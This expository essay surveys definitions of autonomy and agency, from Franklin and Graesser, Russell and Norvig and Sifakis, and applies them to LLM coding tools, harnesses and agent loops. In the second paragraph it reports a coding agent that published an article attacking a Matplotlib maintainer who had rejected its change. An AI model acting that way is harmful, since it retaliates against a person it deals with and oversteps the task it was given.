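# What Makes a System Autonomous: Definitions, Criteria and Their Application to LLM-Driven Tools

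## Agents, automation and LLM-driven tools

People call a machine autonomous when it works without someone directing each step. Engineers applied the word to robots and driverless cars before they applied it to software built around large language models (LLMs), the text-producing programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. There is no single test for autonomy, so two competent people can disagree about the same tool. Suppose a programmer gives an LLM-driven tool a bug report one afternoon, and by morning it has changed three files and every test passes. One colleague calls the tool autonomous because nobody intervened overnight. Another disagrees because people chose the bug, wrote the tests that defined success, and could have switched the tool off at any moment. They agree about what happened but disagree about which of those facts would make the tool autonomous.

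A similar case became public in February 2026. A coding agent under the name MJ Rathbun had offered a change to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs, and after the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published an article attacking him. In a follow-up carried by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh reported that the agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the article eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but thought it still unclear whether its operator had directed the article. By "autonomously" he must therefore have meant something like "with nobody at the keyboard". The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the aim had been to see whether an autonomous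 agent could contribute to open-source projects. The operator was using "autonomous" to describe the set-up, regardless of what the agent went on to do.

### Agent, environment and feedback loop

An agent, in the broad engineering sense, is a system that takes in information about its environment and acts on that environment in pursuit of goals. The environment is everything outside the agent that it can observe or affect. A household thermostat fits this definition and is the first of five examples in Joseph Sifakis's *Autonomous Systems* (2018). Its environment is a room and a heater. Its sensor takes in information by measuring the temperature, and its actuator carries out commands by switching the heater on or off. The goal is to keep the temperature within a range, say 19 to 21 degrees. The thermostat follows a rule that turns the heater on when the temperature falls to the minimum and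 off when it reaches the maximum.

These parts form a feedback loop, because each action changes what the sensor reads next. The heater warms the room, the reading climbs, and at 21 degrees the rule turns the heater off. The loop also responds to events that the thermostat cannot cause or prevent. Sifakis divides the changes in an environment into controllable ones, which the agent triggers, and uncontrollable ones, which occur on their own. If someone opens a window, the thermostat can neither detect the window nor shut it, but the temperature drops and the heater comes on. A timer that runs the heater from six to eight every morning has no feedback loop, because it takes no reading, and so it heats the house in July as it does in January.

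A "goal" here does not imply desire; the thermostat's goal is a temperature range set by a person. An agent can also be mere automation, meaning a machine that carries out a task by a procedure fixed in advance, as the thermostat does. Sifakis counts the thermostat as an agent but says it is not autonomous, because it uses an explicit rule to pursue a fixed set of goals.

### Language model, harness and tool call

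An LLM-driven tool is software in which an LLM produces some or all of the decisions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the model itself as a machine for continuing text. Software converts the input text, or prompt, into tokens, which are integers standing for words and pieces of words. The model produces further tokens, and the software turns these back into text. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that one call to the model can use. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop; it answers one prompt and stops.

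A bare model's only sensor is its text input, and its only actuator is its text output. It can write a command to list the files in a folder, but other software has to run the command. That software, called the harness, is ordinary code that supplies the LLM's context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A tool is an operation that the harness makes available, such as reading a file, running a program or searching the web. A tool call is model output, in a set format, that requests one of these operations.

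*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. When a user asks, for example, for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, the harness builds a prompt from the request, standing instructions, a list of available tools, the current folder and a description of the agent's permissions. The model first outputs a tool call to run the command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the call and the file's contents to the prompt, and sends the whole text back to the model. This cycle can run once or hundreds of times before the model ends the turn with an ordinary message, such as a confirmation that the diagram is in place. The session's only record of its earlier steps is the text in the prompt, which Codex resends in full with each call to the model. When this history grows past a set limit, Codex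 replaces it with a shorter version so that the work can continue inside the context window.

The parallel with the thermostat is fairly close. The harness serves as sensor and actuator, the files and terminal are the environment, and the result of each command changes what the model receives next. The two differ in how they choose an action. An engineer can write the thermostat's rule on one line and check it, but nobody has written down which command the model will request after a given test failure. Since the same model can run in very different harnesses, it makes more sense to classify the whole system than the model alone. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does so, treating the agent as the integrated system, with its programs, configurations and tool interfaces.

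"Harness" has no settled definition. Anthropic's glossary for its coding tool calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it, which makes the harness everything except the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the word only for the software that runs the loop, and calls the added tools and memory the scaffold. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions: a loop, tools, management of what enters the context window, and at least one control that works even if the model does not follow instructions, such as a limit or an automatic check. Anthropic's broader sense is more useful for comparing tools, because some of them have no loop.

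When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces outputs which people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. They don't imply that the agent understands or intends anything. "Choose" and "decide" can safely be used in the same sense.

### Workflow and agent loop

In a workflow, program code fixes the sequence of steps and calls the LLM at certain points for particular tasks. In an agent loop, the LLM chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide for developers, drew a similar distinction between predefined code paths and models that direct their own process and tool use. Some of Anthropic's customers used "agent" only for fully autonomous systems that run for long periods, while others used it for software that follows a set workflow. In a short note on the guide, also titled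 *Building effective agents*, Willison complained that most people who use the word seem to assume everyone shares their definition.

Research on automatic program repair draws the same distinction under other names. *RepairAgent* (2024) contrasts a model that plans and executes its own sequence of actions with one that a hard-coded algorithm queries. *PatchPilot* (2025) sorts bug-fixing tools into "agent-based planning" and "human-based planning". The second name is apt because a workflow follows a plan that a person made before the bug report arrived.

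A workflow can repeat steps without being an agent loop. In one workflow Anthropic describes, one model call drafts a text and another criticises it, round after round, but the code sets that order. The model's output can also affect the route a workflow takes. In a routing workflow, the model classifies a customer's message as, say, a refund request, and the code sends it down the branch for refunds, but a programmer wrote every branch. The orchestrator, a model that breaks a job into subtasks nobody listed in advance and hands them to other model calls, is harder to place. Anthropic classes this pattern as a workflow although the model chooses the subtasks, so the boundary is less sharp than the two definitions suggest.

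Whether a workflow is an agent depends on the definition. Reid and colleagues call a system an agent only if it has the loop. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats even a single model call as a degenerate case of an agent call, with one answer and no external action. Under a definition broad enough to include a thermostat, a workflow that reads test results and changes files is also an agent, but none of these definitions settles whether it is autonomous.

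### Four versions of one coding tool

Suppose, for example, that four versions of a coding tool use the same LLM and are given the same bug: an online shop adds the shipping charge twice when a customer changes address at checkout.

When using a chat assistant to fix code, a programmer finds the function that computes the total, pastes it into the chat with a description of the fault, and receives a corrected version. The programmer then pastes this into the file, runs the tests, and copies any error message back into the chat. This feedback loop depends on the programmer, because the model receives only what the programmer pastes into the chat and cannot change the files itself.

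The workflow starts when a bug report comes in. A program prompts the model to assign the report to a category (checkout, search or customer accounts) and then to write a patch (a small set of code changes). The program then runs the tests. If they pass, a programmer reviews the patch; if they fail, a programmer receives the report with a note of the failure. The steps run in the same order for every bug, and the program doesn't return to the first step even when the tests show that the category was wrong.

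Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) built Agentless, a real system of this type, to find out whether bug fixing needed agents at all. The model narrowed the search from files to classes and functions and then to the places to edit, produced several candidate patches, and wrote tests to reproduce the fault. Ordinary code ran the tests and used the results to rank the patches, and the model never decided which step came next.

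A person gives the task agent one bug to fix and tells it to stop when the tests pass. The steps in between form an agent loop. The model might begin by looking for a test that covers address changes. If there is none, it might write one that reproduces the double charge, search for every line that adds shipping, edit one of them, see another test fail, undo the edit and try elsewhere. A second run on the same bug might take another route. Xia and colleagues noted in 2024 that agents could take 30 or 40 actions on one issue, and objected that this made their decisions hard to follow and debug. The tests matter because their results don't depend on the model's own judgment. Anthropic warns in its glossary that without such a check, only the agent determines when it has finished.

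The standing agent runs continuously. Its harness keeps a file of notes that the model wrote during earlier jobs, such as which parts of the code are fragile or which fixes reviewers rejected, and loads this memory at the start of each new job. The shipping bug is in a backlog with eighty others, and the model, not a person, reads the list and picks what to work on. An agent loop like the task agent's then runs, and when it ends the model picks again.

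OpenAI's Symphony resembles the standing agent. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex*, describe a service that watches a team's issue tracker, starts a coding agent for every open issue and restarts agents that crash or stall. However, Symphony uses ordinary scheduling code to choose which issue to start, whereas the standing agent leaves that choice to the model. Symphony also changed from a workflow to an agent loop as it developed. In early versions, the model only wrote the code, and scripts handled later steps such as running the tests and submitting the change. The developers found this too limiting and switched to giving agents objectives and tools.

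### Four questions in one word

"Autonomous" can describe which functions a machine performs, where its goals come from, how far people control it, or how well it performs. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The colleague who called the bug-fixing tool autonomous was thinking of what it did overnight, while the one who disagreed was thinking of who had set the goal and who could stop the work. A third might have said no because the patch was poor.

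The functions needed to fix the shipping bug are finding the faulty code, working out a change, applying it, testing it and responding to a failure. With the chat assistant, the machine works out the change and a person does the rest. The task agent performs all five functions. Sifakis bases his account of autonomy on this division of labour. In his view, a system becomes more autonomous as the machine takes over from people, and he lists five functions that it can take over.

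A machine can do all of those jobs for a goal that somebody else set, as the task agent does. The standing agent chooses among goals, but people filled the backlog and decided that it should choose among bugs. Symphony's agents go a little further, because when they find a performance problem outside their task, they can file a new issue that no person asked for. A person still evaluates and schedules the issue.

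A user's control over an agent can change while everything else stays the same. Claude Code, for example, lets users switch between permission modes. In plan mode, the tool reads files and proposes changes without editing the source code. In auto mode, a separate model reviews most actions in the user's place. The model that does the coding can be the same in both. Reid and colleagues define autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently, and they hold that approval checkpoints in the harness govern it. By that definition, switching modes changes the agent's autonomy without changing its ability to do the work. Approval in advance is only one form of control. Symphony's developers lost another, the ability to correct an agent midway, when they stopped supervising sessions and began assigning tickets, and some results missed the objective entirely.

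How well a tool performs is a separate question from how much it leaves to the model, though people easily confuse the two. In 2024 Agentless, which follows a fixed order of steps, solved 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a test set drawn from real Python projects, at a cost of $0.70 per problem. No open-source agent had solved more at the time. Those scores are now out of date, and Reid and colleagues describe rapid gains in what agents can do since late 2024, much of it from training models specifically for multi-step work with tools. But the comparison still shows that a tool can leave less to the model and get better results. An agent can also choose two hundred steps in a row and fail to fix the bug. People probably confuse the two questions because poor performance is a reason to keep a tool under close control and good performance is a reason to relax that control.

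## Acting without intervention: definitions from research on software agents

In the 1990s, computer scientists were building programs they called agents, which sorted a user's email, searched networks or tidied up files. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, tried to answer colleagues who kept asking how an agent differed from any other program. They collected ten definitions, along with a list of frequently asked questions that deliberately gave none. They suspected that each author had generalised from a few examples, as they admitted they had done themselves. Most of the definitions call for some form of autonomy, but they differ on what it requires.

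### Five definitions

José Brustoloni offered an early definition of an autonomous agent in 1991. As Franklin and Graesser quote it, an autonomous agent is a system capable of autonomous, purposeful action in the real world. Brustoloni also required the agent to be reactive, meaning that it responds in good time to outside events that can happen at any moment. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that the real-world condition rules out software. The definition does little to clarify autonomy because it uses the word "autonomous" to define "autonomous agent".

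Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab defined agents in a way that includes software. Her 1995 definition, which Franklin and Graesser also quote, describes a computational system that inhabits a complex, changing environment, senses and acts in it autonomously, and thereby achieves the goals or tasks for which people designed it. The key word is "autonomously". In *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, Maes (1994) had called an agent autonomous if it "decides itself how to relate its sensor data to motor commands" in a way that serves its goals. If it also improves with experience, it is adaptive, which she treated as a separate property. She contrasted these agents with older AI programs, such as those for medical diagnosis, which relied on a human operator to notice a problem, describe it to the program in symbols and carry out the solution. The chat assistant in the shipping-bug example depends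 on its user in much the same way.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, described what they took to be the most general use of "agent". Their "weak notion" has four conditions:

- Autonomy: the agent operates without the direct intervention of humans or others, and has some kind of control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people, in some agent language.
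- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and doesn't only respond.

Some AI researchers, they added, used a stronger notion that also described agents in terms of belief, intention or obligation.

Franklin and Graesser's own definition requires a system to be part of an environment, to sense it and act on it over time, to pursue "its own agenda", and to act in ways that affect what it senses later. The system counts as autonomous because it pursues its own agenda and because, as they explain, no other entity has to supply its input or interpret and use its output.

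In "Intelligent Agents", a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) apply the word "agent" to anything we can regard as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and effectors to change them. They treat autonomy as a separate property that comes in degrees. A system is autonomous to the extent that its behaviour is determined by its own experience rather than by knowledge its designer built in. They give the example of a clockmaker who knows that a customer will fly to Australia on a certain date and builds in a mechanism to move the clock's hands by six hours at the right moment. The clock then shows the correct time, but the intelligence seems to belong to the clockmaker.

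An agent can respond to its environment and still lack autonomy in this sense. Russell and Norvig also consider an agent that remembers everything it has perceived and looks up the right action in a table. A chess agent of this kind would respond to every move its opponent makes, yet they say it has no autonomy at all, because the designer worked out every response beforehand. If the environment changed in some unexpected way, the agent would have no suitable response. They still think it reasonable for designers to supply some knowledge along with the ability to learn, because an agent with no built-in knowledge would have to start by acting at random.

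### Running unattended, having control, learning from experience

Wooldridge and Jennings require an autonomous agent to run without direct intervention and to control its own actions and internal state. Russell and Norvig use a third criterion, reliance on experience.

"Some kind of control" is vague, but Wooldridge and Jennings also describe an agent as a self-contained process that keeps its own state and communicates by messages. This suggests that others can send it requests but can't change its variables directly. If a controller opens and closes the vents of a greenhouse, any computer on the network might be able to overwrite its settings or force a vent open. Even if nobody does so all summer, and the controller runs without intervention, it has no control over its state or actions because it couldn't have stopped anyone who tried. A chess program, by contrast, can pick its own moves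 without anyone being able to alter how it weighs a position, yet still need someone to type in the opponent's moves and move its pieces. Control depends on how a system was built, not on whether people intervene during a given period.

An agent can be autonomous without complete control over its actions. Franklin and Graesser discuss Sumpy, a program that looks after a Unix file system and consists of four smaller agents, some of which can suppress the actions of others. They compare a suppressed agent to a person in jail or in a lift, who has lost some freedom of movement but is still autonomous.

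The clock with the Australian mechanism can run for years without anyone touching it, yet its behaviour owes nothing to experience. A spam filter that starts with no rules and asks its user to mark each message as wanted or unwanted learns almost all of its behaviour from experience, but only because the user intervenes all day. Russell and Norvig knew that people also used "autonomous" to mean roughly "not under the immediate control of a human", and they called their own sense stronger. The spam filter suggests that their sense is different rather than stronger, because every system that met a stronger sense would also run without a person's immediate control.

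A system can also have control without relying on experience, or the reverse. The chess program has control over its moves but does not rely on experience if programmers wrote every rule by which it weighs a position. A heating controller that has learned a household's habits over several months relies on experience, but it lacks control if anyone in the family can overwrite its schedule from a phone.

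### A thermostat, a backup program and a virus

The table shows how each definition classifies an ordinary thermostat, a program that copies a computer's files to a second disk at 2 a.m. every day, and a virus that copies itself into other programs. It includes Franklin and Graesser's own verdicts on the thermostat and on viruses. The other entries are based on the wording of each definition.

| Definition | Thermostat | Nightly backup | Virus |
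|---|---|---|---|
| Brustoloni | Agent, of the simplest kind | No, it acts only inside a computer | No, for the same reason |
| Maes | Probably not: one goal, simple surroundings | Probably not | Possibly, on a busy network |
| Wooldridge and Jennings | No: takes no initiative, sends no messages | No: ignores events between runs | No, unless it communicates with other agents |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes, at the low end | No, if it stops between runs | Yes |
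| Russell and Norvig | Agent without autonomy | Agent without autonomy | Agent without autonomy, if its routine is fixed |

Maes's definition is the hardest to apply. Its phrase "decides itself" can't exclude a device for following a rule that its designer wrote, because Maes's own examples include a robot that follows walls in this way. One of its modules steers towards the wall when the distance rises above a threshold, and another steers away when it falls below one. This is very close to a thermostat's rule, so a thermostat doesn't fail the definition just because an engineer decided how temperature readings lead to heating. However, Maes also expected an agent to balance several goals in surroundings that change unpredictably, which counts against the thermostat.

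Franklin and Graesser accepted the thermostat as an agent with some embarrassment, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". A person sets the temperature, but they allow an agent's "own agenda" to consist of goals "designed in by some other agent". "Own" therefore has to mean that the goal is now part of the device and guides what it does without further instructions. A plain electric heater has no agenda in this sense, since it stays on or off until someone switches it. Having such a goal requires much less than generating one, and little more than a feedback loop. A system can also pursue its own goal while acting for someone else. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) uses "agent-for" for a system that serves somebody else's purpose, as a thermostat does when it pursues the temperature range built into it.

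The thermostat is also a problem elsewhere in Franklin and Graesser's paper. They list properties that agents can have and say that every agent, by their definition, has the first four. One of these is being goal-oriented, which they explain as not simply acting in response to the environment. A thermostat only responds to its environment, so either it isn't an agent or their definition requires less than they thought. Sifakis avoids the problem by calling the thermostat an agent but not an autonomous one.

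The closest case to the backup program in Franklin and Graesser's paper is a payroll program. They say it is not an agent because its output would not normally affect what it senses later, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until something calls it again. The first objection may not apply to a backup program that copies only files changed since its last run, since each run affects which files the next one skips. The second still applies, because the program stops between runs. However, Franklin and Graesser count Back-Up, one of the four agents inside Sumpy, as an agent because it runs continuously, with its own access to the file system and its own simple agenda. The same job can therefore be done by an agent or by an ordinary program. Their example is a spell checker, which is typically not an agent when a writer calls it up at the end, but might well be one if it watches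 and corrects as the writer types. The verdict also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the system includes the scheduler that wakes the backup program, it runs continuously.

Franklin and Graesser list viruses as a class of software agents without arguing for it, but the case is easy to reconstruct. A virus searches for uninfected programs and copies itself into them, which changes what it finds on its next search. Its author gave it the goal of spreading and may have no way to stop it. Of the three examples, it is the least under anyone's control. But by Russell and Norvig's measure, a virus that repeats its author's routine and learns nothing has no autonomy, and neither does the thermostat.

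### Is the class too broad?

Franklin and Graesser objected that Russell and Norvig's definition makes every program an agent if receiving any input counts as sensing and producing any output counts as acting. Russell and Norvig themselves treat a calculator's square-root function as a very simple agent and a clock as a degenerate one, with nothing to perceive. Describing systems in mental terms does not by itself narrow the class. Wooldridge and Jennings repeat Shoham's example of a light switch, which one can consistently describe as a cooperative agent that transmits current when it believes someone wants it to. Shoham objected that this description gains us nothing, because we understand the switch well enough to explain it mechanically. Wooldridge and Jennings concluded that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description needs mental terms. This definition excludes the light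 switch, but it also makes whether a system counts as an agent depend partly on how much the observer knows.

*Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents* applies the objection to the term "autonomy" itself. The paper argues that autonomy means making one's own laws in biology, philosophy, ethics and law, and that loose use of the word has left AI and robotics without a concept they need. A system that only regulates itself would not qualify. A thermostat, for example, would be excluded because it follows a law that someone else made.

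Franklin and Graesser conceded that their class was "no doubt" too large to be useful as it stood, and proposed subdividing it, as mathematicians do. A mathematician starts with a very general definition, such as that of a topological space, and adds conditions to pick out the narrower classes about which there are interesting theorems. Researchers could likewise add learning, or the ability to move between machines, and speak of "mobile, learning agents". Russell and Norvig instead considered the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems, and did not mean it to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

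Subdividing works well for "agent" but less well for "autonomous". In Franklin and Graesser's scheme, autonomy belongs to the general class, so their examples of a thermostat and a schoolteacher both have it, and calling them autonomous doesn't distinguish them. The differences that people usually care about have other names. For example, the difference between a workflow and an agent loop falls under "flexible", which they define as having actions that are not scripted. Someone who buys an "autonomous agent" in their sense can conclude from the label only that it isn't an ordinary program.

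### Bent's case against loose use of "agent"

Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise" term, though they thought disagreement over the word might not matter as long as people were building useful things. Bent (2025) argued in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that it did matter. Bent compares two papers from one AI conference. The agents in one are language models connected in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while those in the other learn by trial and error to play games such as hide-and-seek. Bent argues that when "agent" covers both, benchmarks for agents test different things, results become hard to reproduce, and lawmakers may adopt an incomplete or outdated definition. The appendix to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reports similar confusion in product descriptions. Some define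 an agent only as something that uses artificial intelligence, which leaves unclear whether a program that answers a single prompt is one.

The definitions clearly conflict, but the harm to policy is mostly a prediction. Bent's example is an advocacy group's definition that people in public policy had already cited, but the definition's author co-wrote the article that cites it.

Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. It must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way. It must pursue goals through several steps of planning and action, and adapt those goals to circumstances. It must also track the state of its environment across interactions. Bent rates systems that meet all three as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning and autonomy. A plain thermostat fails the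 goal requirement because its target is fixed. The border is still not sharp, because Bent excludes older expert systems partly for not learning, although learning is not one of the three requirements.

Bent expects some researchers to object that a stricter definition would stifle new work, and others to object that five dimensions oversimplify or that nobody can impose terminology on a whole field. Bent replies that the scheme uses degrees, leaves room for further dimensions and relies on voluntary adoption. Even researchers who reject the three requirements could follow Bent's more modest advice to say which dimensions they mean, and to what degree.

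Bent separates autonomy from learning. A standard robot vacuum cleaner gets an intermediate rating for autonomy because it works alone for long periods and returns to its charger when the battery runs low. It rates lowest on learning because it doesn't improve with experience. Russell and Norvig, who tie autonomy to learning, would have to call the same robot barely autonomous.

However, Bent's autonomy rating also depends on how well a system copes with errors. At the threshold level, a trading program uses prearranged responses, such as halting trades. At the advanced level, a factory controller works out a new response to a combination of equipment failures that has never happened before. This makes autonomy partly a measure of skill. If two inspection drones fly without a pilot and one crashes in a strong gust, Bent's scale would rank the other higher, even though both operated equally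 free of human intervention.

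## Sifakis's five functions

Most definitions from the 1990s require an autonomous agent to work without intervention or to control its own actions, but they barely describe the work itself. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, wanted an account that would show which parts of a human operator's job a given machine does. He was interested in cars, power grids and factories where machines gradually take over from operators. He published his account as a preprint in November 2018 and as a book chapter in 2019.

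Engineers described autonomous systems with many terms, such as self-healing, self-optimising and self-organising, which Sifakis thought people used without understanding them well. Some of these terms also fit ordinary systems. For example, programs on a network that follow explicit rules and exchange unambiguous messages are self-organising if they can switch between several ways of coordinating. Sifakis therefore does not treat self-organisation as a mark of autonomy.

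### The definition

According to Sifakis, an agent is autonomous if it can achieve a set of coordinated goals by its own means, with no human intervention, and adapt to changes in its environment. "Coordinated" seems to mean that the agent has to pursue its goals together, without meeting one at the expense of another. For example, a self-driving car has to arrive on time without hitting a cyclist.

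*Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) loosens the 2018 condition about intervention by allowing a little, but also extends it to other machines. The system must carry out its functions with little or no help from humans "or from other systems". A delivery van steered by a central traffic computer would meet the 2018 condition, because no person intervenes, but would fail the later one.

The definition comes with a list of five functions: perception, reflection, goal management, planning and self-adaptation. Five months earlier, in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, Sifakis (2018) had defined autonomy in almost the same sentence but named only three aspects: choosing among goals, carrying out planned operations, and adapting. The longer list adds perception and reflection, which an agent uses to work out what is going on around it. A robot car badly needs both because the images from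 its camera don't identify pedestrians.

How many of the five a system must have is a separate question from what each of them does.

### What enters and leaves each part

*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) illustrates the functions with a self-driving car surrounded by three other vehicles, a pedestrian and a traffic light.

Perception turns raw signals, such as camera images, into a list of identified things. For this car, the list contains the three vehicles, the pedestrian and the light, with their positions and speeds. It also contains the car's own speed and acceleration, because the agent is the software that drives the car and has to monitor the car too. To sort the signals, perception needs concepts such as "car" and "pedestrian", which it gets from a shared store of knowledge.

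Reflection builds a model of the environment from this list of detected objects. Despite its name, it does not involve a system thinking about itself. The model has variables for each object's present state and, unlike the list, includes the changes that could come next, such as the pedestrian stepping off the kerb or the car ahead braking. It must be updated as the street changes. Sifakis notes that each agent models only the part of the environment it can observe, so two robot cars at the same junction may have conflicting models.

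Goal management takes the model and the full set of goals and selects the goals to pursue now, which must be compatible with one another in the present situation. Critical goals, which the agent must never violate, get priority over best-effort goals, such as saving fuel. Sifakis says that choosing among goals is often an optimisation problem, in which the agent looks for the feasible states that score best under a set of constraints. But the choice can be hard to reduce to a score. Harel and colleagues describe a factory vehicle with an urgent, expensive delivery that may be at risk because of a safety issue, where the right decision also depends on the legal and business risks of the company that programmed the vehicle.

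Planning uses the chosen goals and the model to produce commands for the actuators. If the goal is to avoid a collision, the commands combine braking, acceleration and steering. Sifakis and Harel call goal management the system's strategy and planning its tactics.

Self-adaptation supervises the other four functions. It takes in the environment model and the results of monitoring, and produces new knowledge and instructions for goal management. Sifakis lists two kinds of instruction. The first changes the parameters that affect which goals the agent chooses. For example, if a car learns on a wet road that it needs 40 metres to stop instead of 25, overtaking may no longer be safe. The second adds or removes a goal, either because something exceptional has happened or because another agent has asked for it.

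The agent repeats this process in a cycle. Sifakis and Harel suggest about a tenth of a second per cycle for safe driving, or 108,000 cycles on a three-hour journey. Most plans take longer than one cycle, so any new goal has to fit with the goals the car is still pursuing. For example, a car halfway through overtaking a lorry can't simply adopt the goal of leaving at the next exit.

### Knowledge from design and knowledge from running

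All five functions draw on a common store, which Sifakis calls the Knowledge Repository. He defines knowledge as truthful information that an agent can use to understand a situation or solve a problem. It can be a fact, such as the top speed of a type of car, or a procedure, such as a method for parking. He admits that it is not always possible to establish truthfulness rigorously. A mathematical proof about a program is at the rigorous extreme, while what a system has learned from examples is closer to common sense, which is useful but has no theory behind it.

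The designers supply some of this knowledge before the agent starts work. It includes maps, the agent's goals, methods for producing further knowledge, and the types of agents and objects it may meet and how they behave. The agent acquires the rest while it runs. Monitoring may reveal that a sensor has failed or that someone has broken into the system, and learning may settle what an ambiguous image shows or improve an estimate of how long an operation takes.

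The knowledge that designers build in also limits what the agent can learn about its surroundings. When a self-driving car joins a group of vehicles following a leader, its model needs new coordination rules. Sifakis says the car can update the model only if the change matches a pattern already in the repository. If the designers never thought of such groups, the car might detect six vehicles close together but have no way to represent what they are doing.

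Russell and Norvig think built-in knowledge reduces an agent's autonomy, but Sifakis does not. He compares this knowledge to the innate knowledge of humans and wants an agent to start with a great deal of it, including a faithful model of its initial environment. He judges autonomy by whether the machine can use its knowledge to handle situations as they arise, wherever that knowledge came from.

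### Five systems compared

Sifakis introduces the five functions by comparing five machines, from a thermostat to a robot car. The table combines his descriptions with a similar comparison in slides he presented in July 2019.

| System | Environment | Inputs | Goals | Method of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A room and a heater | Temperature; whether the heater is on | One, fixed | An explicit rule with two modes, on and off |
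| Automatic train shuttle | The shuttle's cars, equipment and passengers | Numbers for position, speed and the state of equipment | Several, fixed | An explicit rule for safety; commands worked out during operation for changing load and for comfort |
| Chess robot | Board, pieces and opponent | Position of the pieces, from still images | Sub-goals that change during the game | Plans made during play, with the help of stored patterns |
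| Soccer robot | Players, ball, goalposts and lines | Positions and speeds, from moving images | Changing mix of attack and defence | Plans made during play against the clock, with stored and newly gained knowledge |
| Robot car | Vehicles, obstacles, traffic signals and communication equipment | Positions and movements, from several kinds of sensor | Changing, and possibly in conflict | Plans made while driving, with stored and newly gained knowledge |

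The machines differ most obviously in their inputs. The thermostat and the shuttle receive numbers with fixed meanings, while the other three receive images and must identify what is in them. The chess robot's images are easier to interpret because the pieces stand still and can occupy only a limited number of positions. The soccer robot has to extract the same sort of information while everything moves.

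Sifakis says that the chess-playing robot chooses among strategies, each of which corresponds to a sub-goal, so it needs goal management as well as planning. But its model of the environment never has to change, because the board always has 64 squares and the rules stay the same.

In the slides, the soccer robot and the robot car have the same entry for how they meet their goals. They differ mainly in their environments. A soccer match has a known number of players and a rule book, while a robot car meets an unpredictable number of road users under traffic rules that Sifakis describes as dynamic and hard to formalise. Cars' goals may also conflict, as when two cars try to enter the same gap in a lane, and the cars have to resolve the conflict in real time.

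### Why the thermostat is only automated

Taken alone, the definition might seem to cover a thermostat, which works without human help and responds when the weather changes. One could object that the definition requires a set of goals and a thermostat has only one, but that objection would not rule out a fridge with separate target temperatures for its two compartments.

The thermostat fails because it performs none of the five functions. Its input is already a number, so perception has nothing to interpret. It keeps no model of the room, has no other goal to choose, makes no plans, and cannot change its own temperature range. Sifakis calls its fixed rule an explicit controller and says the thermostat's environment is fully observable and controllable. Sifakis and Harel say the same of lifts, which use fixed control policies to pursue simple goals.

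An explicit controller is a complete rule that specifies in advance what to do in every situation the machine can distinguish. Someone plans a thermostat's behavior before it leaves the factory, and the device only applies the result. Chess has far too many positions for such a rule, so the chess robot has to plan during the game. In this account, automation and autonomy differ largely in who does the planning and when. A workflow's sequence of steps is planned in advance, so in that respect the workflow is automated, like the thermostat.

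A person performs the functions that a thermostat lacks, such as deciding that the house should be warmer in the evening and noticing when a window is open. Sifakis argues similarly that industrial controllers automate production, while the qualified staff who supervise and coordinate the process provide the autonomy.

Sifakis sets stricter criteria for an autonomous agent than Franklin and Graesser, who counted a thermostat as one. The drawback is that his verdict depends on the details of a system's design. If a heating controller forecasts how fast a particular house will cool and works out each evening when to switch on, it has a model and makes plans, even though its owner may not be able to tell it from an older thermostat.

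### Controllable and uncontrollable actions

Planning is hard partly because the agent's actions aren't the only ones that change its environment. Sifakis therefore models the environment as a set of states, and both controllable actions (the agent's own) and uncontrollable ones can move it from one state to another. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) gives two examples. A chess player controls their own moves but not their opponent's. A self-driving car controls its speed and steering but not the weather, pedestrians or other cars.

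These examples are hard to reconcile with some of Sifakis's earlier remarks. In 2018, he called the environments of both the thermostat and the chess robot fully controllable. But the chess robot doesn't control its opponent's moves, and a thermostat can't stop someone from opening a window. He may have meant that nothing in these environments is hidden and that the possible events are few and known, which is true of chess at least.

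### A planning example

Sifakis explains planning with a small diagram in which the agent must avoid a state called Bad and should eventually reach a state called Target. The following example works the same way.

A hospital delivery robot is at the loading bay (Start) and has to bring a package to a ward (Target). Action *a* takes it into the yard (state 1), where a forklift may hit it (Bad). Action *b* takes it into a corridor (state 2), where someone may shut the door and leave it with a longer route to the ward (state 3). The robot can reach the ward from states 1, 2 and 3.

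| State | What the agent can do | What the environment can do |
|---|---|---|
| Start | *a*, which leads to 1; *b*, which leads to 2 | Nothing |
| 1 | Go to Target | Move the system to Bad |
| 2 | Go to Target | Move the system to 3 |
| 3 | Go to Target | Nothing |

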